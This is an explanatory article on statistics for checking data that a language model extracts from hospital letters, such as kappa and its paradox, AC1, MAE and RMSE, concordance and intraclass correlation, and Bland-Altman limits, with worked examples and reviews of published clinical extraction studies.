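Unlike plain kappa, weighted kappa distinguishes the two models, but it can be high even when very few ratings match exactly. If the patients were evenly split between none, mild and moderate pain, and the model rated every one of them one category too high, it would get no patient right and still have a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.57. The share of exact matches is therefore worth reporting as well.

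The pattern of disagreements may also suggest a way to reduce them. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for satellite and map data on several scales. On the ease-of-access scale, they disagreed only between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted kappa. The raters discussed the boundary between those levels before scoring the remaining models.

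Quadratic weights sometimes give a lower figure than linear weights. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court judgments, reports 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights for one field. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever gives the higher figure.

### Two fields with 90% agreement

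The hospital also has a field for whether the patient had an operation. Nearly everyone with a broken hip has one, so the counts look quite different.

| | Nurse: yes | Nurse: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 90 | 5 |
| **Model: no** | 5 | 0 |

The agreement is 90%, as it was for "lives alone". Since both sides wrote "yes" for 95% of patients, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, or the prevalence problem, because it appears when one category is much more common than the rest.

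Two other coefficients avoid the drop by replacing Pₑ. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets Pₑ to 0.5 for any yes-or-no field, which simplifies the formula to 2Pₒ − 1 and gives 0.80 for both fields. PABAK depends only on the percent agreement, so it adds no information to that percentage.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers across the two sides. For the operation field this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. For K categories, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general form as the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ), divided by K − 1. AC2 is a version with weights for ordered categories. Gwet reasons that raters know the answer for most records and guess at random on only some of them. He takes a lopsided field as a sign that they guessed little, so the correction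 is small.

AC1 can be as high as 0.89 even when the model misses every patient who had no operation. The nurse found five such patients, and the model marked all five as operated on. The five patients it marked as not operated on had all had surgery. If the hospital used this column to study patients treated without surgery, the study would include only patients who had surgery. When the nurse and the model each write "no" five times, 90 matches out of 100 is the lowest number possible. Like the program that left the penicillin column blank, one that wrote "yes" for every letter would reach 95% agreement, and its AC1 would also be 0.95.

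| Measure | Question it answers | Role of the reference | Lives alone | Operated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do the two values match? | Either | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity for "no" | How many of the nurse's "no" records did the model find? | Correct | 90% | 0% |
| PPV for "no" | How many of the model's "no" records does the nurse confirm? | Correct | 90% | 0% |
| F1 for "no" | How well do the two sets of "no" records overlap? | Correct, though swapping sides changes nothing | 0.90 | 0 |
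| Cohen's kappa | How far is agreement above random matching at each side's own base rates? | One more rater | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with partial credit for near misses | One more rater | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far is disagreement below that of randomly paired values? | One more rater | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | How far is agreement above what raters would reach by guessing on a few records? | One more rater | 0.80 | 0.89 |
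| PABAK | How far is agreement above a coin toss? | One more rater | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the operation field, the model's sensitivity and PPV for "yes", the common category, are both 94.7%. A checker who reports results only for that category would also miss the problem, and so needs to report them for every category.

### Experts who rejected different labels

This problem arose in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that carry out scientific tasks on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the systems' written records, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and the links between steps. Three experts then judged whether each label in 25 records was correct. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.067.

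Ríos-García and colleagues explain that nearly all the verdicts were "correct", which lowers kappa, and they report a PABAK of 0.853 as the more informative figure. They rightly conclude that disagreements were rare. However, they compared three pairs of experts on steps and on links, and kappa was slightly negative in four of these six comparisons. Given the number of labels each expert rejected, this means that the two experts in each of those four comparisons never rejected the same label. One expert rejected about 7% of the step labels and 13% of the link labels. Another rejected fewer than 1% of either, none of which the stricter expert had rejected.

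The study is therefore good evidence that experts accept most of the model's labels, but weak evidence that they can recognise a wrong one. Ríos-García and colleagues also point out that the experts agreed with the model more often (95.7% of the time) than with each other. That is almost unavoidable here, because if every expert accepts about 96% of the labels and each rejects different ones, any two of them will agree on only about 92%.

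### Which coefficient to prefer

Supporters of AC1 say that kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. Gwet calls AC1 a "paradox-resistant" alternative to an unstable kappa in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, describes four pairs of clinicians who agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000. Their AC1 values were closer to the percentages of agreement, at 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000.

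The better argument against kappa is that it is unstable when nearly all records fall in one category. Pₑ is then close to Pₒ and the denominator of kappa is close to zero, so a change in one or two records can change kappa substantially. This happened in *From Judgments to Issues*, where weighted kappa ranged widely and was sometimes negative on ratings dominated by one category, so the study relied on AC2 for those ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendation, prefers AC2 for the same reason.

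Very small samples can make kappa meaningless. Rowe and colleagues had two people check 14 of the model's labels for who was affected by a harm. They agreed on 12, but kappa was 0 because one of them had accepted all 14. Kappa is always 0 when one person accepts everything and the other does not, however often they agree. AC1 for the same ratings was 0.835. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters agreed on 14 out of 14 models for one attribute, and the reported kappa was 0.00. If all the scores are identical, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so the zero is only a convention.

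Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to the term 2π(1 − π), which AC1 subtracts from the observed agreement. This term is the probability that two independent raters disagree when each says "yes" with probability π. As one category becomes more common, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 subtracts less for it.

Two raters who each independently say "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of records. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. Even if they disagree as often as their base rates allow, AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured the bias against a true value he had defined within AC1's own framework.

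Kappa can reveal differences that percent agreement and PABAK miss. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small language models judged whether a chatbot's answers to patients recommended laboratory tests or a specialist. Few answers made either recommendation. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of answers, with a kappa of 0.000, while Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24%, with a kappa of 0.375. PABAK is about 0.92 for both pairs, although only Olmo and Qwen picked out some of the same rare answers.

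Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, argue that the data cannot settle this dispute because each coefficient assumes a different model of guessing, and nobody observes the guessing. They recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each category and at least one other coefficient.

Menzner and Leidner also ask when a joint "no" should count, the same question that joint absences raise. Adding irrelevant options to a list raises the raw agreement without making the raters more reliable. But when aircraft engineers leave most boxes on a list of defects empty, deciding which boxes to leave empty is part of their work. Menzner and Leidner's answer depends on whether the raters considered every option and whether confirming an absence is as valuable as confirming a presence.

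This dispute matters less for checking a model than the number of papers about it suggests. When one category dominates a field, a kappa near zero is a fair warning that nobody has shown the model and the reference can find the same rare cases, but it doesn't show that the values are mostly wrong. The AC1 figure gives the opposite impression with equally little detail. The hospital mainly needs to know how many unoperated patients the model found and how many patients it wrongly labeled as unoperated, and the four counts show both.

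The hospital can learn more by putting enough rare cases into the sample. Fang and colleagues recommend a reference set that is balanced across the categories, and the hospital could use the operating theatre's log to find letters about patients who weren't operated on. *Hippo* (2026) shows the effect of balance on kappa. Two people judged whether 200 successes by AI agents on web tasks were genuine or accidental, with roughly half of each kind. They agreed on 97.5% of the cases, and kappa was 0.95. This result describes the balanced sample, and both kappa and the PPV would be different in the full dataset if accidental successes were rarer or more common there.

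### Why fixed cut-offs don't work

Many researchers describe kappa values with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. A kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. Liu and colleagues use 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement and say that many texts require 0.80.

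One objection to kappa is that it depends on how common a category is, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the patients who live alone and 90% of those who don't. In a hospital where half of the patients live alone, its kappa is 0.80. In one where 5% do, its kappa is 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.60, the model would pass in the first hospital and fail in the second. Only about a third of its "yes" answers would be right in the second hospital, which may be a good reason to reject it there, but the PPV shows this problem more clearly than kappa does.

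The number of categories also affects kappa. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), two people classified the purpose of 60 messages between AI agents, with a kappa of 0.47. Most of the disagreements were between similar purposes, such as an idea and a decision. After the researchers merged the purposes into four broad groups, the kappa for the same people and messages rose to 0.60. The increase came from merging the categories, which also left the field with less information.

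A reader may also apply a cut-off to the wrong reliability figure. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a single annotator's grades had an alpha of 0.571, below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. But the study used a panel's average grades, which had a reliability of 0.802.

Researchers also cannot carry the verbal scale over to another coefficient. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which compares patients' reports after tonsil surgery, applies the same bands to kappa and AC1 and relies on AC1 when the two differ. Vach and Gerke reject this practice because AC1 is usually higher, often by a wide margin, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also states that the two are not comparable. In the study of personality disorders, one pair of clinicians would have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement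 by AC1 for the same set of diagnoses.

James describes a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks from replication. A second group repeats the same task, and its results show how much agreement is realistic. The hospital could learn from this how much agreement people can reach using its definitions, but not whether that is enough for the intended use. For the operation field, the hospital could instead require the model to find at least nine in ten patients who had no surgery, and limit the number of patients wrongly identified as having had none to what a nurse has time to weed out.

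## Which measures suit numbers?

Nearly every measure for a numeric field starts from the model's value minus the reference value. A positive difference means the model's value is too high.

### Average errors and rare large ones

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs. The median absolute error is the middle one when the checker sorts them by size. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight by squaring the differences before averaging them:

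MAE = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

RMSE = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

The median absolute error, mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) are all in the units of the field. Suppose a hospital checks the ages a model copied for 100 patients. The model got 99 right but recorded an 83-year-old as 43, an error of 40 years. The median absolute error is 0, the MAE is 0.4 years and the RMSE is √(1,600 / 100), or 4 years. A second model that misstated every age by 0.4 years would have the same MAE, although its errors would hardly matter.

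Comparing the RMSE with the MAE quickly shows whether errors vary in size. The two are equal if all errors have the same size, and here the RMSE is ten times the MAE, the largest ratio possible with 100 records.

A language model that copies values tends to get most of them exactly right and a few badly wrong, whereas a blood pressure monitor is usually a little off on every patient. For a copied field, the share of exact values and a list of the largest errors are therefore more informative than any average of the errors.

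### Errors that leave a pattern

Relative error is the absolute difference between the model's value and the reference value, divided by the reference value. Logarithmic error is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's value to the reference value. In base 10, this error is 0 for a correct value, 1 for a value ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low. Mrs K.'s haemoglobin was 10.8 g/dL, so a model that gave 108 g/dL would have a logarithmic error of 1.

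| Mistake | Model's value | Difference | Relative error | Logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit (mmol/L) | 6.7 | −4.1 | 38% | −0.21 |
| Decimal point lost | 108 | +97.2 | 900% | +1.00 |
| Decimal point one place too far left | 1.08 | −9.72 | 90% | −1.00 |
| Value from the neighbouring row | 12.9 | +2.1 | 19% | +0.08 |
| Rounded guess | 12 | +1.2 | 11% | +0.05 |

The two decimal mistakes are equally bad, but their relative errors are 900% and 90%. Logarithmic error treats them alike. It also makes unit mistakes easy to find, because every haemoglobin in millimoles per litre will have a logarithmic error of about −0.21, which produces a spike in a histogram of the errors. The checker still has to read some letters, since 108 could be a decimal mistake or the correct figure in grams per litre. Logarithms don't work for fields that can be zero, such as the number of earlier fractures.

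Values from a neighbouring row leave no such spike. If the model skips a line while copying a table and the haemoglobin column shifts by one patient, almost every patient gets another patient's value. The column's average and spread barely change, so the mean difference is close to zero.

Guesses can have a low MAE because a typical value is usually close to the true one. If haemoglobin on arrival averages 12 g/dL with a standard deviation of 1.5, a program that writes 12 for every patient has an MAE of about 1.2. The same MAE from a model is no evidence that it can tell patients apart, so the checker should always calculate the MAE of a constant guess.

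### Why a high correlation proves little

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and any rising straight line gives 1, even if the paired values differ. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double layer of fat. Plotting the readings against half the readings gives a perfect correlation, though one set of numbers is twice the other.

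Lin's concordance correlation coefficient corrects for this. Lin's paper, *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), describes it as a correlation about the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two values are equal. The formula is

ρc = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where sₓᵧ is the covariance of the two columns, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The coefficient also equals r multiplied by a factor for how far the best-fitting line departs from the 45-degree line, as the statistics software company MedCalc explains in its manual.

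If the reference values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a model doubles each of them, the covariance is 400, the variances are 200 and 800, and the means are 30 and 60. Lin's coefficient is then 800 / (200 + 800 + 900), or about 0.42, while r is 1. The table compares this model with three others.

| Model's values | r | Lin's coefficient | Mean difference | Median absolute error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
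| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 (doubled) | 1.00 | 0.42 | +30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 (ten too high) | 1.00 | 0.80 | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 10, 40, 30, 50 (rows swapped) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 5 (one decimal error) | 0.11 | 0.09 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

The model that doubled the values has a perfect r, while the model that swapped rows has a lower r but the lowest MAE in the table. The last model got four of five values exactly right, but its single error lowers r to 0.11. Lin's coefficient is 0.80 both for the model that is always ten too high and for the one that swapped rows. Subtracting 10 would correct every value from the first, but no arithmetic can correct swapped rows, so the checker also needs the mean difference to tell these cases apart.

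Published comparisons of instruments contain the same mistake. In one example from Bland and Altman (2003), *Applying the Right Statistics*, readings from two bone density scanners had a correlation of 0.98, but nearly all the readings from one scanner were higher than those from the other, by about 0.02 g/cm². In another, ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging gave kidney volumes that differed by about 25% on average, which a correlation coefficient would not have shown.

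Correlation is still useful for checking whether two columns contain the same information on different scales, which is one reason researchers often use it to compare a model's ratings with people's. It would also expose the slipped column, whose correlation with the reference would be near zero if the patients are in no particular order.

### The same errors in a more varied sample

Correlation also depends on which records are in the sample. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small version of the same meter. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94 for everybody, 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. If correlation measured agreement, the meters would agree less well in each subgroup than in the whole group, which is absurd.

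This is because r depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of the values. Lin's coefficient does too, so switching to it does not solve the problem. In the following example, the reference is exact and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 g/dL in each of three groups of patients.

| Standard deviation of haemoglobin in the group | MAE | r | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
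| 0.5 g/dL | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 g/dL | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 g/dL | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model is equally accurate in all three groups. A checker can raise the correlation, deliberately or by accident, by including some very anaemic patients. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the checked sample across the range of numeric scores. This is sensible because otherwise a few common values dominate the result, but balancing usually widens the spread. Bland and Altman discuss a study of ultrasound estimates of birthweight in which the sample contained so many small babies that its standard deviation was 1,050 grams, compared with 560 in ordinary births. This wider spread raises the correlation. In a balanced sample, the MAE within each part of the range is still informative, but the sample's correlation does not apply to the full table.

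### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the records. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, split the remaining variation into two parts. One is systematic difference, such as a rater who always scores a little higher, and the other is noise. The ICC for absolute agreement is

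σ²(records) / (σ²(records) + σ²(systematic) + σ²(noise))

The ICC for consistency ignores systematic differences between raters. For two raters' scores x and y, absolute agreement requires y = x, while consistency allows y = x + c for some constant c (Koo and Li, 2016, *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*). A hospital that wants to use the model's haemoglobin values in place of the laboratory's needs absolute agreement.

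For the model that was always ten too high, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the absolute agreement ICC is 0.83. For the model that doubled everything, they are 0.80 and 0.48. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute agreement ICC suggests a systematic difference.

Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, and an ICC is hard to interpret if the paper reporting it doesn't name the form. The checker must choose between agreement and consistency, and also decide whether the ICC describes a single measurement or an average of several. Averages have higher ICCs, so a hospital that will run the model once per letter should use the form for single measurements.

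With only two columns, the absolute agreement ICC for single measurements and Lin's coefficient are nearly the same calculation, so reporting both adds nothing. The two values differ noticeably in tiny samples, as with the 0.48 and 0.42 for doubling, but are almost identical with a hundred records.

### How far off could one value be?

None of these coefficients indicates how wrong Mrs K.'s haemoglobin might be. Bland and Altman proposed a method that does. The checker calculates the mean difference d̄, which estimates the systematic difference, and the standard deviation s of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between the limits of agreement:

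d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s

For the two breathing meters, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8. Rounding 1.96 to 2, Bland and Altman obtained limits of −79.7 and 75.5. The small meter could therefore read about 80 below or 76 above the large one, which they considered unacceptable for treating patients. They also compared two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood. One read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, with limits of −2.0 and 2.8. They judged these differences small enough for either method to be used.

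The meters' data also show that verbal scales for coefficients help little. Calculated from the 17 published pairs, the absolute agreement ICC is 0.95 and Lin's coefficient is 0.94. Koo and Li call an ICC above 0.90 excellent, although they ask readers to judge by its confidence interval. On the scale that MedCalc reproduces for Lin's coefficient, 0.90 to 0.95 is moderate. The limits of agreement, however, show that the meters agree too poorly for use with patients.

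Koo and Li would object that limits of agreement are the wrong way to measure reliability, which in their view should reflect both correlation and agreement. The objection is fair if the hospital wants to know how well the column separates anaemic patients from the rest, since that depends on how much patients vary. It is weaker if a doctor will act on one patient's value.

The limits assume that the errors are about equally large across the range. When the errors grow with the value, Bland and Altman take logarithms first, which turns the limits into ratios. For two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, the limits were 0.80 and 1.27, so one measurement was usually between 20% below and 27% above the other.

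Limits of agreement also assume that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which is seldom true of copied values. In the example of 100 ages, the mean difference, with the sign ignored, is 0.4 years and the standard deviation is 4, which gives limits of about −7.4 and 8.2. Yet 99 of the ages were exact and one was wrong by 40 years. A histogram of the differences shows this immediately, but Bland and Altman noted with regret that researchers adopted their scatter plot far more readily than their histogram. The limits suit values that the model estimates or judges, where small errors in both directions are common.

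### Plotting the differences

The scatter plot has the difference on the vertical axis, but statisticians disagree about what belongs on the horizontal axis. Bland and Altman use the average of the two values, and *Comparing methods of measurement* uses systolic blood pressure to show how a plot against the standard method can mislead. Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argues for plotting against the reference value when one of the two methods is a reference method. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, urges researchers to replace the plot with regression, which fits a line that predicts one measurement from the other.

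Whether to plot the differences against the reference or the average depends on which column contains the errors, so the choice is easier to make for a particular hospital than in general. If the nurse sometimes types a haemoglobin value too high, each such error makes the reference larger and the difference (model minus reference) more negative, so a plot against the nurse's values slopes downwards even if the model is perfect. If the laboratory's database is exact and only the model makes random errors, each value that is too high raises both the difference and the average, so a plot against the average slopes upwards. The average is therefore better when both columns contain errors, and the reference is better when it is practically exact.

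Regression has the same weakness. Bland and Altman simulated 100 pairs of measurements with random errors in both and no systematic difference, and the fitted line was Y = 1.49 + 0.84X. The slope was below 1 only because X contained errors, but a reader could easily conclude that the second method exaggerates low values and understates high ones.

When the reference is exact, however, a sloping pattern is evidence that the model's error varies with the true value. If the model writes 12 whenever it cannot find a haemoglobin value, the points for those patients lie on a straight diagonal line in the plot, because 12 is too high for anaemic patients and too low for the others.

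### Errors that change a decision

Suppose the hospital uses the table to find patients who arrived with a haemoglobin below 8 g/dL, for a study of blood transfusion. If a model reports 8.1 instead of 7.9, the study misses a patient, whereas reporting 11.9 instead of 13.0 is a much larger error that doesn't affect who is included. The checker can measure errors that cross the threshold by converting both columns to a yes-or-no field, "below 8", and calculating sensitivity and PPV. Even a small systematic difference can matter a great deal. If every reported value is 0.2 too high, the study misses every patient whose haemoglobin is at least 7.8 but below 8.0.

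The largest errors aren't always the most harmful. A range check that rejects haemoglobins below 3 or above 25 g/dL would catch both 108 and 1.08, but it would accept 6.7, which results from using the wrong unit. Mrs K., whose haemoglobin was 10.8, would then wrongly join the study.

For these reasons, the intended use has to determine the acceptable error. Bland and Altman reason that a difference of 10 litres per minute between the meters would not affect a patient's treatment, but a difference of 100 probably would. They want researchers to set the limit before the analysis, and later called the choice "a clinical, not statistical decision".

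For a copied field, the hospital might write down beforehand that at least 98% of values must be within 0.05 g/dL, that the mean difference must be below 0.1, and that no more than one patient in 200 may be on the wrong side of 8. A tolerance alone is not enough, because it counts errors of 0.2 and 97.2 as equally bad.

The acceptable difference also has to be compared with the confidence intervals of the limits of agreement, not just the estimates. Bland and Altman's upper limit of agreement, 75.5, had a 95% confidence interval from 40.9 to 110.1 because they had tested only 17 people. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement*, judge agreement by the confidence intervals of both limits. If the acceptable difference had been 80, the meters would have passed on the estimates but failed on the intervals.

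Sometimes no method could meet the required level of agreement. When the same people used the same meter twice, the two readings could differ by up to about 43 litres per minute on the large meter and 56 on the small one, so the two meters could not be expected to agree within 10 litres per minute. Likewise, if two careful nurses reading the same letters differ by more than the study can tolerate, the letters are a poor source for that field, and widening the limit would only hide this.

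### Dates

Dates can be treated as numbers, since subtracting one from another gives a difference in days. Relative error makes no more sense for dates than for years, and correlation is even less useful than usual. If admissions are spread evenly over ten years and the model's dates have random errors with a standard deviation of 30 days, the correlation is 0.9996.

Typical date errors produce recognisable differences. A year that is off by one gives a difference of 365 or 366 days, and swapping day and month gives a difference close to a whole number of months. For example, a swap changes Mrs K.'s admission from 4 March to 3 April, 30 days later. Only 132 of the 365 dates in a year become a different valid date when swapped, because the day has to be 12 or lower and differ from the month.

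If a model swaps day and month whenever the result is a valid date, and admissions are spread evenly over the year, 64% of the dates are still right, so the median error is 0. The mean difference is also 0, because every swap that moves a date forward has a counterpart that moves one back. A checker who reports only these two measures would find nothing wrong, although more than a third of the dates are false. The MAE, however, is about 46 days.

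Errors in dates often matter because researchers calculate intervals from them. If Mrs K. left on 16 March and the model swaps the day and month of her arrival, giving 3 April instead of 4 March, her stay comes out as −18 days, which is clearly impossible even without a reference value. For a patient who arrived on 3 April and left on 16 April, the same mistake turns a stay of 13 days into a believable 43. A one-day error would barely affect the average length of stay, but it could change whether a patient is counted as having had surgery within a day of arriving.

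Some letters give only part of a date, such as "early March 2026". If the nurse enters 1 March as a placeholder and the model enters 5 March, the four-day difference reflects only how each filled in the missing day. The checker should compare such dates by month, and the table needs a way to mark the day as unknown.

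## Which types of field go wrong, and what does an overall score hide?

Scoring each field separately usually shows that some are much less accurate than others, and a nurse should reread those first. Published studies disagree about which fields these are. In some, the model does best on numbers and dates, while in others it does worst on them. The models in these studies are older than today's, so the differences between fields are more informative than the scores themselves.

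### Dates and numbers ahead of categories

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, studied ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. They had small language models, which can run on a clinic's own computer, fill in a table of 185 fields for each of 49 reports. A research assistant filled in the same table by hand. Ultrasound experts had prepared and double-checked the reference values. The most accurate model, gpt-oss:20b, got these shares of the values right:

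| Attribute type | Number of fields | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Category | 157 | 77.3% |

(The published counts add up to 184, one short of 185.)

The model's errors with dates and numbers were mostly mechanical. For example, it sometimes failed to split a three-dimensional measurement into its three fields. Simple rules can catch many of these errors. Text and category fields required interpretation, because the model had to recognise negations and translate each doctor's wording into the clinic's fixed terms. The matching rule also lowered the score for text because it counted correct paraphrases as errors. It ignored only differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation.

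The research assistant scored 98.4% overall and the model scored 86.0%. With 185 fields per report, that is about 3 errors per report for the assistant and 26 for the model. The assistant rarely misread a report and made most errors by breaking the data entry rules, for instance by leaving a nodule's three dimensions together instead of splitting them across three fields.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model and the assistant make complementary errors, and suggest that software should check the dates and numbers while people review the fields that need interpretation. People are clearly better than the model at the categories. Even if all of the assistant's errors had been in the categories, the assistant would still have got about 98% of them right. But text and categories make up 176 of the 184 fields, so people would still have to review nearly the whole table.

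### Agreement on dates that nobody recorded

Results for dates were much worse in a study of breast cancer records from Moscow. Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract data on 7,756 patients from Russian free text. Oncologists then annotated a random 366 of these records by hand. The fields included the tumour's grade (1 to 3), scores for three receptors on its cells (ER and PR from 0 to 8, HER2 from 0 to 3+), and Ki-67, the percentage of tumour cells that are dividing. The model also had to give the date of any relapse, with separate fields for local relapses and those elsewhere in the body.

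| Field | Records with a value on both sides | Reported agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ki-67 | 204 | 85.2% | intraclass correlation 0.882 |
| Grade | 146 | 88.0% | weighted kappa 0.887 |
| HER2 | 213 | 92.6% | weighted kappa 0.935 |
| ER | 180 | 91.8% | weighted kappa 0.997 |
| PR | 181 | 91.0% | weighted kappa 0.975 |
| Date of local relapse | 4 | 94.8% | none |
| Date of distant relapse | 19 | 88.8% | none |

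The date of local relapse has the highest reported agreement in the table, at 94.8%. However, Meretukov and colleagues counted a record as a match when the date was missing on both sides, as it was in 346 of the 366 records. There were 347 matches in total, so only one of the other 20 records matched. For distant relapse, 325 records matched, but 314 of these were empty on both sides, so only 11 of the other 52 (21%) matched.

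The remaining errors were mostly dates that only one side had recorded, in 16 records for local relapse and 33 for distant relapse. When both sides gave different dates, the median gap was about six years for local relapse and 410 days for distant relapse. Meretukov and colleagues note the joint absences and call the relapse dates unreliable. They based their main conclusions on overall survival, which they took from structured hospital data and not from the model.

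The ER row looks contradictory because a kappa of 0.997 requires almost every pair to match, but the reported agreement is only 91.8%. The two figures probably have different denominators. No whole number of matches out of 180 gives 91.8%, but 336 out of 366 does, and the other agreement figures also fit a denominator of 366 and not the number of pairs. Kappa can be calculated only where both sides have a value, so it covers only the 180 pairs.

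The published figures allow a likely reconstruction. When Meretukov and colleagues accepted a difference of one point, agreement rose to 92.9%, or 340 records, so four pairs differed by exactly one point. If the other 26 disagreements were all records in which one side had left the field empty, the ER scores break down as follows:

| Records counted | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 366 | 336 | 91.8% |
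| The 206 with a value on at least one side | 176 | 85.4% |
| The 180 with a value on both sides | 176 | 97.8% |

Four one-point differences among 180 pairs would give a weighted kappa just below 1. On this reading, the model and the oncologists almost always gave the same score when both gave one. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether the record contained a score, which kappa does not measure.

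Ki-67 has a different problem, in which a small average error may come from a few very large ones. The MAE was 2.61 percentage points and the RMSE was 10.23. If a model gets most values exactly right and its errors are all the same size, that size equals the square of the RMSE divided by the MAE, which is about 40 points here. Thirteen errors of 40 points and 191 exact values would give an MAE of 2.5 and an RMSE of 10.1, close to the published figures.

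The real errors must have varied more than that, but the plot of differences does show a few outliers near 40 points, even though the typical patient had an error of zero. The study later used a Ki-67 of at least 40% to help define a high-risk group of 75 patients, so errors this large can change which patients are in it.

### Naming the errors

Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, sorted errors by kind. They trained a small model, CMR-EXTR, to extract 52 fields, mostly measurements such as the volume of a heart chamber, from heart MRI reports. They tested it on 220 reports, or 11,440 values, and compared it with two general models, each run with and without software that forced its output to follow a fixed schema.

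Besides omissions, they distinguished three types of error. An inexact value is within 10% of the correct one. A confusion is a value that the model took from another field. Output is invalid if software cannot read it as JSON.

| Model | Omission | Inexact | Confusion | Invalid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, free format | 166 | 5 | 104 | 780 | 90.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, schema enforced | 102 | 6 | 186 | 156 | 96.07% |
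| Llama-3.2-1B, free format | 2,519 | 590 | 1,432 | 4,004 | 25.31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, schema enforced | 162 | 163 | 5,634 | 0 | 47.91% |
| CMR-EXTR | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 99.65% |

Every number in the "invalid" column is a multiple of 52, because an unreadable answer makes all 52 fields invalid. The 780 invalid values of GPT-OSS-20B came from only 15 reports, which the hospital could run again. Confusions are harder to find. When Yu and colleagues enforced the schema on the small Llama model, its invalid output disappeared and its omissions fell by more than 90%. But its confusions nearly quadrupled, leaving almost half of all its values well-formed but wrong.

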